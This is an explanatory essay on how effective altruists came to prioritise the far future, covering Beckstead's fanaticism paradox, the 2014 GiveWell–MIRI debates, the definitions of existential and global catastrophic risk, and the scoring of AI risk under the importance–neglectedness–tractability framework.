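In the worked example, a one-in-a-million cut in risk, multiplied by a one-in-10,000 chance of the longest future, gives the project a one-in-ten-billion chance of securing that future. Under Risk Neutrality, that chance is good enough to justify the project.

Beckstead tests how far anyone would follow such reasoning with a story about a deathbed. God gives a dying man a ticket with a 99.9% chance of one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.8% chance of 10 years, then for one with a 99.7% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by 10 and the chance by 0.999. (The dissertation prints 0.9999, but its final odds require 0.999.) Every swap looks like a bargain. After 10,000 of them the man holds a ticket for 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and his chance of winning is

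0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. He almost certainly dies at once.

There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, every swap is worth making. On a timid theory, at least one swap is not, even though that swap offers ten times the reward for a tiny extra risk. The third response is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end in something better than its starting point.

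If people rank gambles by expected value, being timid requires a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose that 10 trillion people suffering for a year is already close to the lower limit. In one coin toss, heads means that 10 trillion people suffer for a year and tails gives one person an enjoyable day. In another, heads means that 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year and tails gives that person two enjoyable days. A timid theory favours the second toss, because the extra suffering makes the outcome only slightly worse and the extra enjoyable day outweighs it.

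Period Independence allows no such limit, so together with Risk Neutrality it is reckless, meaning that it ranks a tiny probability of an enormous good above the near certainty of a large one. Philosophers now usually call this fanaticism. Beckstead used that word only when the good is infinite, and showed that recklessness leads to fanaticism in this sense. Suppose someone would give up any certain number of years of life for a tiny chance of some far larger number. The same chance of living forever must be even better, so that person would give up any finite life for any chance of an infinite one, however small. A fanatical civilisation would devote nearly all its resources to searching for infinite value, even if it was almost certain that infinite value is impossible and could have built a utopia instead. Giving some credence to several moral theories doesn't avoid this, because if one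 of them is fanatical, maximising expected value across all of them is fanatical too.

"I have no solution to the paradox," Beckstead writes. He advises using the four assumptions for finite outcomes and presuming that whatever leaves our descendants best placed also gives the best chance of infinite value. If the two goals clearly conflict, people should use a timid theory to choose between them. He knew that this was inconsistent, and compared it to Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which physicists used for over a decade although it contradicted itself. But physicists could find out by experiment where Bohr's model went wrong. Beckstead's compromise also limits only the influence of infinite value. Under it, people should still take finite long shots, such as the one chance in ten billion, and donors have to decide about long shots of that kind.

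He later turned the chapter into a journal article with Teruji Thomas, an Oxford philosopher. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. They also argue that people who reject fanaticism must let what happens in remote times and places affect their choices, as in the asteroid case. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found this unpersuasive. He argued that the general principle that distant events should make no difference is itself inconsistent with fanaticism, and that only a restricted version supports fanaticism.

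Others try to keep expected value and avoid the absurd results. In the problem known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, reply that there are many possible muggers, and that the tiny chance that this one is honest is no greater than the chance of some equally vast, unmentioned reward for keeping the wallet. This reply works when there is no evidence on either side, but not against tracking asteroids, because there is good evidence that tracking them makes extinction less likely and none that it makes it more likely.

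A blunter remedy is to ignore tiny probabilities. Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, argues that the case for the far future holds even then. Her argument would not rescue the project in the worked example, but the odds there are minimums. Some researchers whom Beckstead cites put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century above 10%. If a joint effort could remove a tenth of that risk, it would have about a 1% chance of saving civilisation, which is too large to dismiss as tiny. A single donor's share of the effort might still be minute, so the answer depends partly on whether people judge their contributions individually or together.

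## How did effective altruists come to accept the far future as a cause?

Beckstead finished his dissertation in 2013, but a rougher version of its argument had divided donors since about 2009. Readers of LessWrong, the website on rationality that Yudkowsky founded, kept asking GiveWell why it recommended mosquito nets and not work on existential risk. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser went back over these quarrels in emails in early 2014, and Karnofsky wrote a mock dialogue to show how they had felt to him. In it, GiveWell announces that it has found ways to save lives, but a LessWrong reader isn't interested because he thinks future people have value. Karnofsky says he thinks so too, but he knows nothing about existential risk and wouldn't know where to begin. The reader replies that even a chance of reducing the risk matters.

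The reader then demands a probability that humanity will settle the stars. A tiny figure would make Karnofsky sound absurdly overconfident, while a larger one would suggest that he either didn't care about future people or believed mosquito nets were the best way to help humanity reach the stars. He had no idea what the probability was and was as unwilling to say one in ten billion as anything higher, so he stayed vague.

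Karnofsky's position was about what a donor can know. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would help Africa most, he would tell them to spend it fixing teeth. Similarly, he thought someone with two hours a year to think about charity should give to something that people have checked, even if better opportunities exist.

### Four focus areas

In the summer of 2013, people from most of these groups met at the first Effective Altruism Summit. A week later, *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, 2013) listed poverty, movement-building, the far future and animal suffering, in that order. Muehlhauser named the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI as groups working on the far future, along with a centre at Cambridge that might join them if it found funding. He knew of only one organisation working on animal suffering.

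He warned that there were many other ways to divide up the work, but people kept using the list. One reader complained in 2022 that it had helped create the impression that there were no other causes. Muehlhauser has since pointed out that all four had been major themes for at least a few years before the summit, so the list is poor evidence that anyone had changed their mind. But it does show that people working on the far future and people buying bed nets now saw themselves as part of one movement.

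Muehlhauser originally wrote that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones "and therefore" think that nearly all potential value lies in the far future. A reader objected that this doesn't follow, because someone can count everyone equally and still reject Beckstead's Additionality. Muehlhauser removed the "therefore" on LessWrong. At some point he also changed the heading there from "The far future" to "The long-term future". The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, still has the old heading and the "therefore".

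### An essay for Singer's readers

Six weeks after Muehlhauser's list, Singer posted *Preventing human extinction* (Beckstead, Singer and Wage, 2013), an essay he had written with Beckstead and Matt Wage, a former student of his. Many people had come to effective altruism through Singer's work on poverty, and the essay gave them the case for the far future in a few pages, without Beckstead's technical apparatus.

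They begin with asteroids, and put the chance of one large enough to cause extinction this century at around one in a million. They also list engineered diseases, nuclear war and "dangerous future technologies", but never mention AI by name. They argue that even small risks deserve attention, since nobody would ignore a 1-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor. They then ask readers to suppose that the eruption of the Toba volcano about 70,000 years ago had wiped out humanity, as some scientists think it nearly did. The deaths at the time would have been trivial compared with the loss of the 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives that followed.

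Beckstead and colleagues answer readers who deny that anyone benefits from being born by returning to the child who will know only pain. They add that if existence can harm people but never benefit them, it would be wrong to have children at all, because every child runs some risk of a miserable life and nothing makes up for that risk. But children usually benefit their parents and other people, so someone who rejects Additionality can still allow most couples to have them. Beckstead's dissertation deals with such replies at length, but few of Singer's readers would have seen it.

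The essay leaves open how much to spend on preventing extinction, and even whether the best way to prevent it is to improve the lives of people alive today. It doesn't argue against giving to the poor. Singer continued to hesitate, and Oxford Political Review's *Is AI safety rather speculative long termism* (2019) quotes him as finding it hard to choose between a small chance of averting extinction and a high chance of helping "concrete people".

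### Advice to a philanthropist

That autumn an anonymous philanthropist asked Beckstead and Shulman what they would do if money were no object. They answered in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (2013) that they would measure success mainly by very long-run results. They relied on the argument of Beckstead's dissertation and on the view that humanity's prospects may depend heavily on how it handles the next century or so, especially new technology.

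They wanted to look first at five causes: immigration reform, better forecasting, organisations that help donors and workers choose causes, catastrophic risks to humanity, and the reliability of scientific research. Someone who cared only about the near term might well pick immigration reform too, because workers from poor countries produce far more in rich ones. The long-run view mainly changed the weights, giving less to years of healthy life and the incomes of the poor, and more to good government, forecasting and the ability to survive a disaster.

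AI appeared as one of several technologies within the fourth cause, under the heading of an "unusual view we take seriously". When a reader asked why it was included, the reply cited a survey of experts at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk. By their median estimates, AI was more likely than nuclear war or engineered pandemics to cause human extinction this century, but less likely to kill a billion people. The participants already took these dangers seriously, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

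Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation Good Ventures, was surprised that Shulman and Beckstead hadn't mentioned GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's project for looking beyond proven charities. The project was already investigating four of the five causes with her foundation's support. Shulman replied that GiveWell's staff seemed to put less weight on the long run than he and Beckstead did.

### Is the cause neglected?

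On 16 January 2014, Karnofsky discussed the question with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in person. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* includes a summary that Karnofsky wrote and the other two edited. Once the three realized they meant different things by "existential risk", they agreed on a lot.

Karnofsky complained that people kept citing Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as proof that existential risk should come first, although the essay doesn't address how much others are already doing about it. Yudkowsky immediately said this inference couldn't be right. He argued that a sane world would divide its giving among many causes, and that after enough had gone to existential risk, the next donation should go to something like fighting malaria. He had reread the essay and found no errors, but wished it had included a warning that even someone whose only aim is to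 avoid existential catastrophe need not give to charities that work on it explicitly.

Karnofsky guessed that these risks were neglected. When asked how much money he would need to control before he funded work on them, he said less than Good Ventures had. But he first wanted to look harder for existing work. Several times he had come up with an idea that nobody seemed to be working on, then discovered capable people doing a better version of it under another name. He gave the example of asteroids, which he remembered LessWrong readers recommending, though Yudkowsky couldn't think who would have done so. Karnofsky suspected that AI might turn out the same way, with the relevant experts working out of view at Google or the Pentagon.

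### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky thought that many supporters of work on existential risk had never looked at what the world lacked. Instead, he thought, they multiplied a huge number of future lives by a tiny chance of success and treated the result as decisive. The same reasoning would lead the victim in Pascal's mugging to hand over his wallet.

He had earlier argued on GiveWell's blog that donors should adjust such estimates for their unreliability. Suppose that charities typically do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful study of one charity puts it at 10, give or take 1. A wild guess puts another at a million, give or take a million. If the good that charities do and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for each is an average of the typical figure and the new one, weighted by 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. For the charity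 with the careful study, that is

(1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5.

For the other, the new figure has a weight of only one in a trillion, so the best estimate is about 1.000001, well below the one based on the careful study.

But this argument depends mostly on the bell curve, which makes a charity a million times better than average practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. In the health figures that Ord used, the best intervention did 60 times as much good as the median, so extreme cases may be much more common than a bell curve allows. If they are, a guess that a charity does an astronomical amount of good should be discounted less.

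Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging" for a possible problem in designing AI. He and Muehlhauser agreed that multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities is a bad way to decide. They didn't think their own case relied on it, because they considered a catastrophe from AI likely. The objection therefore applies to the LessWrong reader who says "even a chance", but not to Yudkowsky's argument if he was right about the probability.

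They found it harder to say what should replace the multiplication. One of Karnofsky's colleagues thought that GiveWell had no influence on the far future and should deal with present suffering. Karnofsky gave that view nearly equal weight instead of siding with the view that had the larger numbers. Yudkowsky compared this to Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates for rival views get votes in proportion to how likely each view is to be right, and then bargain. Such a parliament can resist a mugger, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could give it a firm foundation.

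### The record of ordinary good works

Karnofsky also argued from history that the people who built steam engines or cured diseases had mostly wanted to solve immediate problems, yet did more for later generations than anyone who tried to plan the distant future. Similarly, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, might leave the world richer and better able to cope with surprises.

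Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser accepted that ordinary good works have a good record, but they worried that faster economic growth would speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on its safety, because work on abilities is easier to divide among many researchers. They were much less sure of this than of their other claims about AI. Yudkowsky also had his own historical example, the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and arranged for Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt.

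Neither side's historical evidence settles much. Almost everyone who has done good was pursuing a near-term aim, so near-term aims would account for most progress even if long-term planning worked better each time someone tried it. A fair comparison would need the success rate of each approach, which nobody had. In the emails, Karnofsky conceded that people who knew a subject well might be justified in setting the historical record aside.

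Yudkowsky still thought it wildly unreasonable to suppose that a search for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar today would happen to find the best charity for the far future. Karnofsky replied that he wasn't claiming this, only that donors who have studied one subject and not the other should give to the one they know. Yudkowsky found this vastly more reasonable and begged him to make the distinction clear in public.

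Karnofsky did so that July in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future*. He accepted that most of the good donors do may go to future generations, and said he would otherwise be less interested in catastrophic risks and scientific research. But he gave Bostrom's argument only limited weight, because it depends on speculative predictions, and he denied that valuing the future, however highly, is enough to decide what to do.

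The economist Robin Hanson commented that saving money for the future is a perfectly solid way to help it. At 2% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1 million in 350 years. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't write instructions for spending money a century from now and trust them to reflect his values. He added that healthy children are also an investment that compounds.

### What was left of the disagreement

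By the end of the January meeting, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky thought they might disagree only about AI. Karnofsky accepted that AI with general abilities might arrive within 50 years. He was more doubtful that it would transform the world, and most doubtful of MIRI's detailed account of the danger and the skills needed to deal with it. He thought that if MIRI was right, it should have won over more impressive technical people by then. Muehlhauser agreed that outsiders had little reason to believe MIRI, and was trying to give them more.

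Muehlhauser predicted that a thousand hours of study would persuade Karnofsky of MIRI's view that AI and engineered diseases mattered more than asteroids, climate change or nuclear weapons. Karnofsky thought he was highly likely to end up supporting MIRI "or something at least as weird". He did change his mind, and Open Philanthropy later expected to recommend at least half of its available money for "long-termist" work.

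They had also disagreed about whether creating a large number of lives is even a tenth as good as saving the same number, and Karnofsky was very unsure. Beckstead joined by email later in 2014 and replied that the case for the long run doesn't require new lives to be worth that much. He argued that a trajectory change that left civilisation 1% worse for ever, through climate change or a slightly flawed AI, could outweigh any short-term benefit, whatever a new life is worth. Karnofsky answered that this was a better argument for making people richer and healthier in general than for preventing extinction, and Beckstead agreed that it somewhat favoured the general approach.

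Karnofsky suggested that treating extinction as about five times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive would lead to most of the same decisions as Bostrom's vast numbers. Beckstead first thought that on this view it would be obviously foolish to build refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe. Then he did the sum. Suppose that there are 10 billion people, a 1% risk of doom and a $1 billion refuge that removes a thousandth of that risk. The benefit is

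5 × 10,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 500,000 lives,

or $2,000 per life, compared with around $5,000 for mosquito nets. He didn't believe that refuges would really work that well. But the sum shows how little of the conclusion has to come from trillions of future people, provided that the risk is as high as 1% and someone can reduce it cheaply.

In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, which the Global Priorities Project published that August, Beckstead again tried to avoid the disputes about population. Beckstead also wrote in a forum comment that the argument could work even if there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

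### Few new arguments

By late 2014, supporters were presenting the far future as the less eccentric option. The forum post *Why long-run focused effective altruism is more common sense* advised them to talk about building a flourishing society now and later, and to mention global health, catastrophic risks and scientific research together. The following spring, Carey's handbook reprinted the essay on extinction and Muehlhauser's list. In the handbook's introduction, Singer and MacAskill listed the movement's results as 1.5 million mosquito nets, six million children treated for worms and $10 million in cash for poor families, but they had nothing comparable to report for the far future.

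At a conference in 2018, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said the movement had shifted towards the long-term future since 2012, even though hardly any of the arguments were new. In the published transcript, *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*, Beckstead agreed and regretted that people like him hadn't acted sooner. He said the main change was visible progress in AI. As for his own delay, he remembered thinking that the idea was "pretty crazy" and wondering what people would say.

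Wiblin had long been suspicious of the claim that work on poverty or animals also happened to be the best way to help the far future. It looked to him like an excuse not to change anything. Beckstead declined to guess at other people's motives. He thought reducing poverty probably did help the far future, but it wouldn't be his first choice for doing so.

Karnofsky had also become less worried about holding views that few others shared. In 2013 he had advised people to test their views by explaining them to others, and to reconsider if only a small, unusual group agreed. By 2018 he thought such groups were right more often than he had once believed. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the group had simply grown comfortable with its own opinions. But the progress in AI was real, and it bore directly on his doubts about whether the technology would transform the world, though not on his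 doubts about MIRI's particular account of the danger.

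## Does it matter whether the cause is called existential risk or global catastrophic risk?

The January 2014 conversation between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser began with a misunderstanding. According to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky took "existential risk" to mean events that would kill everyone more or less at once. The other two meant anything that leaves humanity drastically short of its potential, including surviving on Earth but never settling space. The confusion took up much of the first nine pages of a transcript of more than 40. Yudkowsky also learned that he knew so little about Karnofsky's opinions because he had been searching for the wrong phrase, while Karnofsky called the subject "global catastrophic risk".

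### The competing definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom counts two kinds of permanent world government as existential risks, one that halts technological progress and one that allows progress but realises only a tiny part of the good that progress makes possible.

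Bostrom's 2013 paper kept the definition and clarified that "humanity" includes any intelligent successors. He argued that it might be very good for people to change themselves so much that biologists no longer classed them as *Homo sapiens*, and that ruling this out forever might itself be a catastrophe. But it would be an existential catastrophe if machines without conscious experiences replaced people, because the future could then be rich and capable with nobody there to enjoy it.

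In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation that humanity cannot recover from, and a dystopia it cannot escape.

The word "permanent" is a problem in all of these definitions. Suppose that a tyranny takes over the world and has a 10% chance of falling one day. If only permanent losses count, nobody can say whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe until the regime either falls or outlasts every chance of falling. *Existential risk and existential hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) instead defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the expected value of the future, so the takeover counts from the first day. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys these choices, including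 whether to judge a catastrophe in advance or in hindsight, and whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value.

"Global catastrophic risk" has always been the looser term. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) applied it to anything that might seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small to qualify. A pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would qualify. They deliberately left the range in between vague, though Baum (2009), in a review of the book, treated the upper figures as the threshold. Existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks. Global catastrophes have happened many times. The book's examples include the Black Death, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

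Open Philanthropy uses "global catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the 2008 definition does. It has described such risks as those that could destabilise the world enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or cause extinction. This is closer to Bostrom's existential risk, though the damage need not be as drastic.

| Case | Existential risk (Bostrom and Ord) | Global catastrophic risk (2008 definition) | Global catastrophic risk (Open Philanthropy) |
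|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 10% of people | No, if humanity recovers | Yes | Only if it could do permanent damage |
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent stagnation | Yes | Yes, as an existential risk | Yes, if an upheaval causes it |
| A stable world tyranny | Yes | Yes | Yes in its effects, but it may not destabilise anything |

The labels differ most clearly for the pandemic, which would kill more than 800 million people, 80 times the upper threshold in the 2008 book, and still not be existential. Stagnation raises the opposite problem. It could be existential even if people lived as well as they do now, because the harm appears only in comparison with what they could have had.

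One forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that most supposedly permanent setbacks are cases of early extinction. A civilisation that never leaves the Earth will die with it, long before it would have died if it had settled other star systems, and most of the lost value comes from those missing years. This argument applies to stagnation but not to a tyranny that settles the galaxy.

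### How the label changes priorities

Suppose that one danger has a 1% chance this century of killing a tenth of the world's eight billion people, and that one such disaster in a thousand would also end civilisation for good. A second danger has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths among people alive today are

0.01 × 800,000,000 = 8,000,000 for the first danger, and

0.0005 × 8,000,000,000 = 4,000,000 for the second.

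By this measure the first danger is twice as serious. But its chance of causing an existential catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, compared with 0.0005 for the second. A follower of maxipok would therefore consider the second danger 50 times as serious.

A donor can justify work on either danger without mentioning future generations. Reducing the first danger by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and saving that many with mosquito nets, at $5,000 per life, would cost $4 billion. The existential label matters when a donor has to choose between the two dangers, because it puts almost all the weight on the worst outcomes.

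In the full transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky mentioned that about half of GiveWell's short reviews of possible causes concerned global catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser replied that these were the ones that "knowably don't matter", given where most of the value lies.

Karnofsky thought the distinction implied more precision than anyone had. He argued that nobody can predict what will follow a disaster more damaging than any the world has seen. Climate change, for example, might lead to a war that is worse than the warming itself. He also pointed out that rapid progress in living standards is very recent and that no one fully understands what causes it. It may depend on some mixture of scientific culture and peaceful cooperation that a large enough shock could destroy. If so, a disaster could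 leave billions alive and still keep humanity from ever reaching the stars.

Yudkowsky replied that a danger with a 90% chance of ending humanity's expansion matters 90 times as much as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted the inputs. He thought extinction made up only a small share of the possible global catastrophes from either bioterrorism or climate change, and Yudkowsky agreed. But the comparison depends on how small that share is. In the example above, if one disaster in ten ended civilisation instead of one in a thousand, the first danger would be twice as serious as the second even for a follower of maxipok. No one has data that could distinguish between these two fractions, so Karnofsky was right to distrust a sharp line for pandemics and climate change. Yudkowsky partly agreed that the line was not a sensible way to choose between those two.

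Even so, the broad label can hide important differences. Karnofsky was interested in research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) because it would be most useful if climate change turned out far worse than standard projections. Someone who cared only about the likely harms of warming would have less reason to fund it.

### Why AI is an awkward catastrophe

Yudkowsky thought the real disagreement was about how the future would unfold. If humanity reaches the stars by carrying on roughly as it does now, the main dangers are interruptions such as plagues and wars, and preventing a large interruption is much like preventing a fatal one. But he expected that whether humanity gets there would depend on something unlike anything in the present world, probably AI that improves itself. Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to be one of the steps along the way, but was much less confident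 that anyone could predict which dangers would matter.

Beckstead later suggested in a forum comment that AI is better classed under lasting "path dependence", where an early choice of technology or culture settles what happens long afterwards, than as a global catastrophic risk. The word "catastrophe" suggests a sudden event that kills many people, after which the survivors rebuild. Much of the preparation for catastrophes therefore consists of stockpiling medicine, building shelters and planning for recovery. None of this would help if a small group used the first superintelligent AI to take power permanently, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios from 2002, which might happen without anything visibly going wrong on any particular day.

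Unlike an asteroid strike, AI might also turn out extremely well. Work on AI therefore includes not only avoiding terrible futures but also choosing among good ones, which a count of probable deaths leaves out.

But Beckstead's category leaves something out too. In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of both sudden extinction and a permanently poor future. An AI that killed everyone would be a catastrophe by any definition, and people alive today would have good reason to fear it, whatever they thought about the next million years. AI belongs under both headings, and a funder who uses only one is likely to neglect some of the work.

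### Do other people think extinction is special?

The label "existential risk" relies on Parfit's judgement that the step from near-extinction to extinction is much worse than the step from peace to near-extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how many people share this judgement. They asked 1,251 people in Britain, divided into five groups, to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit had used 99%, but the researchers lowered the figure to make recovery more plausible.

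Most participants put the outcomes in that order. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In the basic version, only 50 of the 213 people who reached this question chose it.

The other four groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and the fourth was told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran the basic and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table gives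 the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the long run. The zebra results and the British sterility results support the claim about victims, though the American increase for sterility was too small to be statistically significant. The evidence that people overlook the long run is weaker, because the basic version doesn't say whether the survivors would recover, while the reminder says that they could and the utopian version says that they do. Someone who feared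 that losing 80% of humanity would finish civilisation, which is close to what Karnofsky feared, had good reason to choose the first difference. Some of the increase under the reminder and utopian versions may therefore come from learning about recovery rather than from thinking harder about the future.

The 86% figure comes from only 28 answers. The researchers found these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to existential risk, where many had probably already come across Parfit's argument. Joining the cause may have shaped their views as much as their views led them to join.

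More recent surveys suggest that the public worries about extinction but doesn't consider preventing it the top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in three American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth, just behind law and order. In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. A 10- to 15-minute lesson on expected value did not lead people to give preventing extinction a higher priority. The surveys did not ask people to choose between preventing extinction and preventing smaller catastrophes, so they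 can't show whether the broader label would persuade more people.

### The names in use

In 2014, while still becoming independent of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy made "global catastrophic risks" one of its main categories, alongside US policy and scientific research. AI entered this category as "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". In 2021 the organisation divided its work into "Global Health and Wellbeing" and "Longtermism", a word then about four years old. In 2023 it renamed the second part "Global Catastrophic Risks". Staff could work under that name without holding any particular view about the far future.

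Open Philanthropy has since renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", a name that includes neither "risk" nor "catastrophe" and fits Beckstead's thinking better than the old one. When the organisation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it kept the new programme name for its AI fund and used "global catastrophic risks" for a separate fund that supports work on several dangers.

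The US Congress also chose the broader label in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The Act orders a federal assessment of dangers including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back on a global scale. It defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction, which excludes permanent stagnation and stable tyranny. Karnofsky had understood the term in nearly the same way in January 2014.

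Without the word "global", the threshold can be much lower. Bostrom and Cirkovic considered 10,000 deaths too few for a global catastrophe. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models applies the term "catastrophic risk" when a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

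## How does the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework favour AI risk?

Donors have to choose between spending money on AI risk and spending it on other causes, such as malaria. GiveWell Labs looked for a systematic way to make such choices in a 2012 blog post on "strategic cause selection", which Open Philanthropy later republished. GiveWell's staff thought that most big foundations chose their causes "from the heart" and began to ask hard questions only when they looked for people to fund. They guessed that the choice of cause explained most of the variation in how much good philanthropists did.

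They listed four qualities to look for. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be. Businesses, governments and local charities should be unlikely to close the gap by themselves. Few other strong funders should be working on it, and those that are should be getting good results. Three of the four concern who else might do the work, so neglectedness was a large part of the method from the start.

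Later versions used three factors: how large a problem is, how few resources go to it, and how much progress more resources would bring. Effective altruists call this the INT framework, for importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

### From ratings to ratios

An early version appears in 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014), which rates eleven causes from 1 to 5. It includes AI under global catastrophic risks instead of rating it separately.

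| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The rows add up to 11, 10 and 10, but 80,000 Hours warned that the numbers didn't correspond to any scale, so a one-point gap could represent a small or an enormous difference. It gave its highest ratings to research on choosing causes and to promoting effective altruism, and admitted that it had reasons to be biased towards both.

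80,000 Hours gave the numbers a defined meaning in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which it developed with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, first published in 2016 and largely rewrote the following year. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), it redefined solvability as the share of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it, which allowed the numbers to be combined. 80,000 Hours particularly credited the work of Owen Cotton-Barratt at the institute.

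Each factor is a ratio:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage growth in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

When someone multiplies the three together, the share solved cancels out, and so does the growth in resources. What remains is

good done ÷ extra person or dollar,

which is what a donor or a jobseeker wants to know.

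The factors vary hugely between problems. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health, more than a thousand times the amount charities spent on factory farming at the time, which was under $100 million. 80,000 Hours therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much and one extra point means about three times as much. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the sum of the three scores measures the good that one more person would do.

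The main entries in the scoring rubric are:

| Score | Scale: cut in extinction risk from solving the problem | Neglectedness: yearly spending or full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or 1 person | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million or 10 people | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million or 100 people | 100% |
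| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million or 1,000 people | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion or 10,000 people | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion or 100,000 people | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion or 1 million people | 0.01% |

### Scoring AI

Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, that 100 people work on preventing it at a cost of $10 million a year, and that doubling their number would remove 1% of the danger. The scores are 16, 8 and 4, which add up to 28. 80,000 Hours equates a total of 28 with a cut in existential risk of 0.001% for each extra person. The same answer comes out by hand. Doubling the field removes 1% of a 10% risk, which is 0.1%, and it takes 100 more people:

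10% × 1% ÷ 100 = 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000.

Now suppose that the field has grown to 10,000 people and $1 billion a year, and that doubling it would still remove 1% of the risk. The neglectedness score drops from 8 to 4, and the total from 28 to 24. In the direct calculation, the same 0.1% reduction now takes 10,000 more people, so each of them cuts the risk by 0.00001%, a hundredth as much as before.

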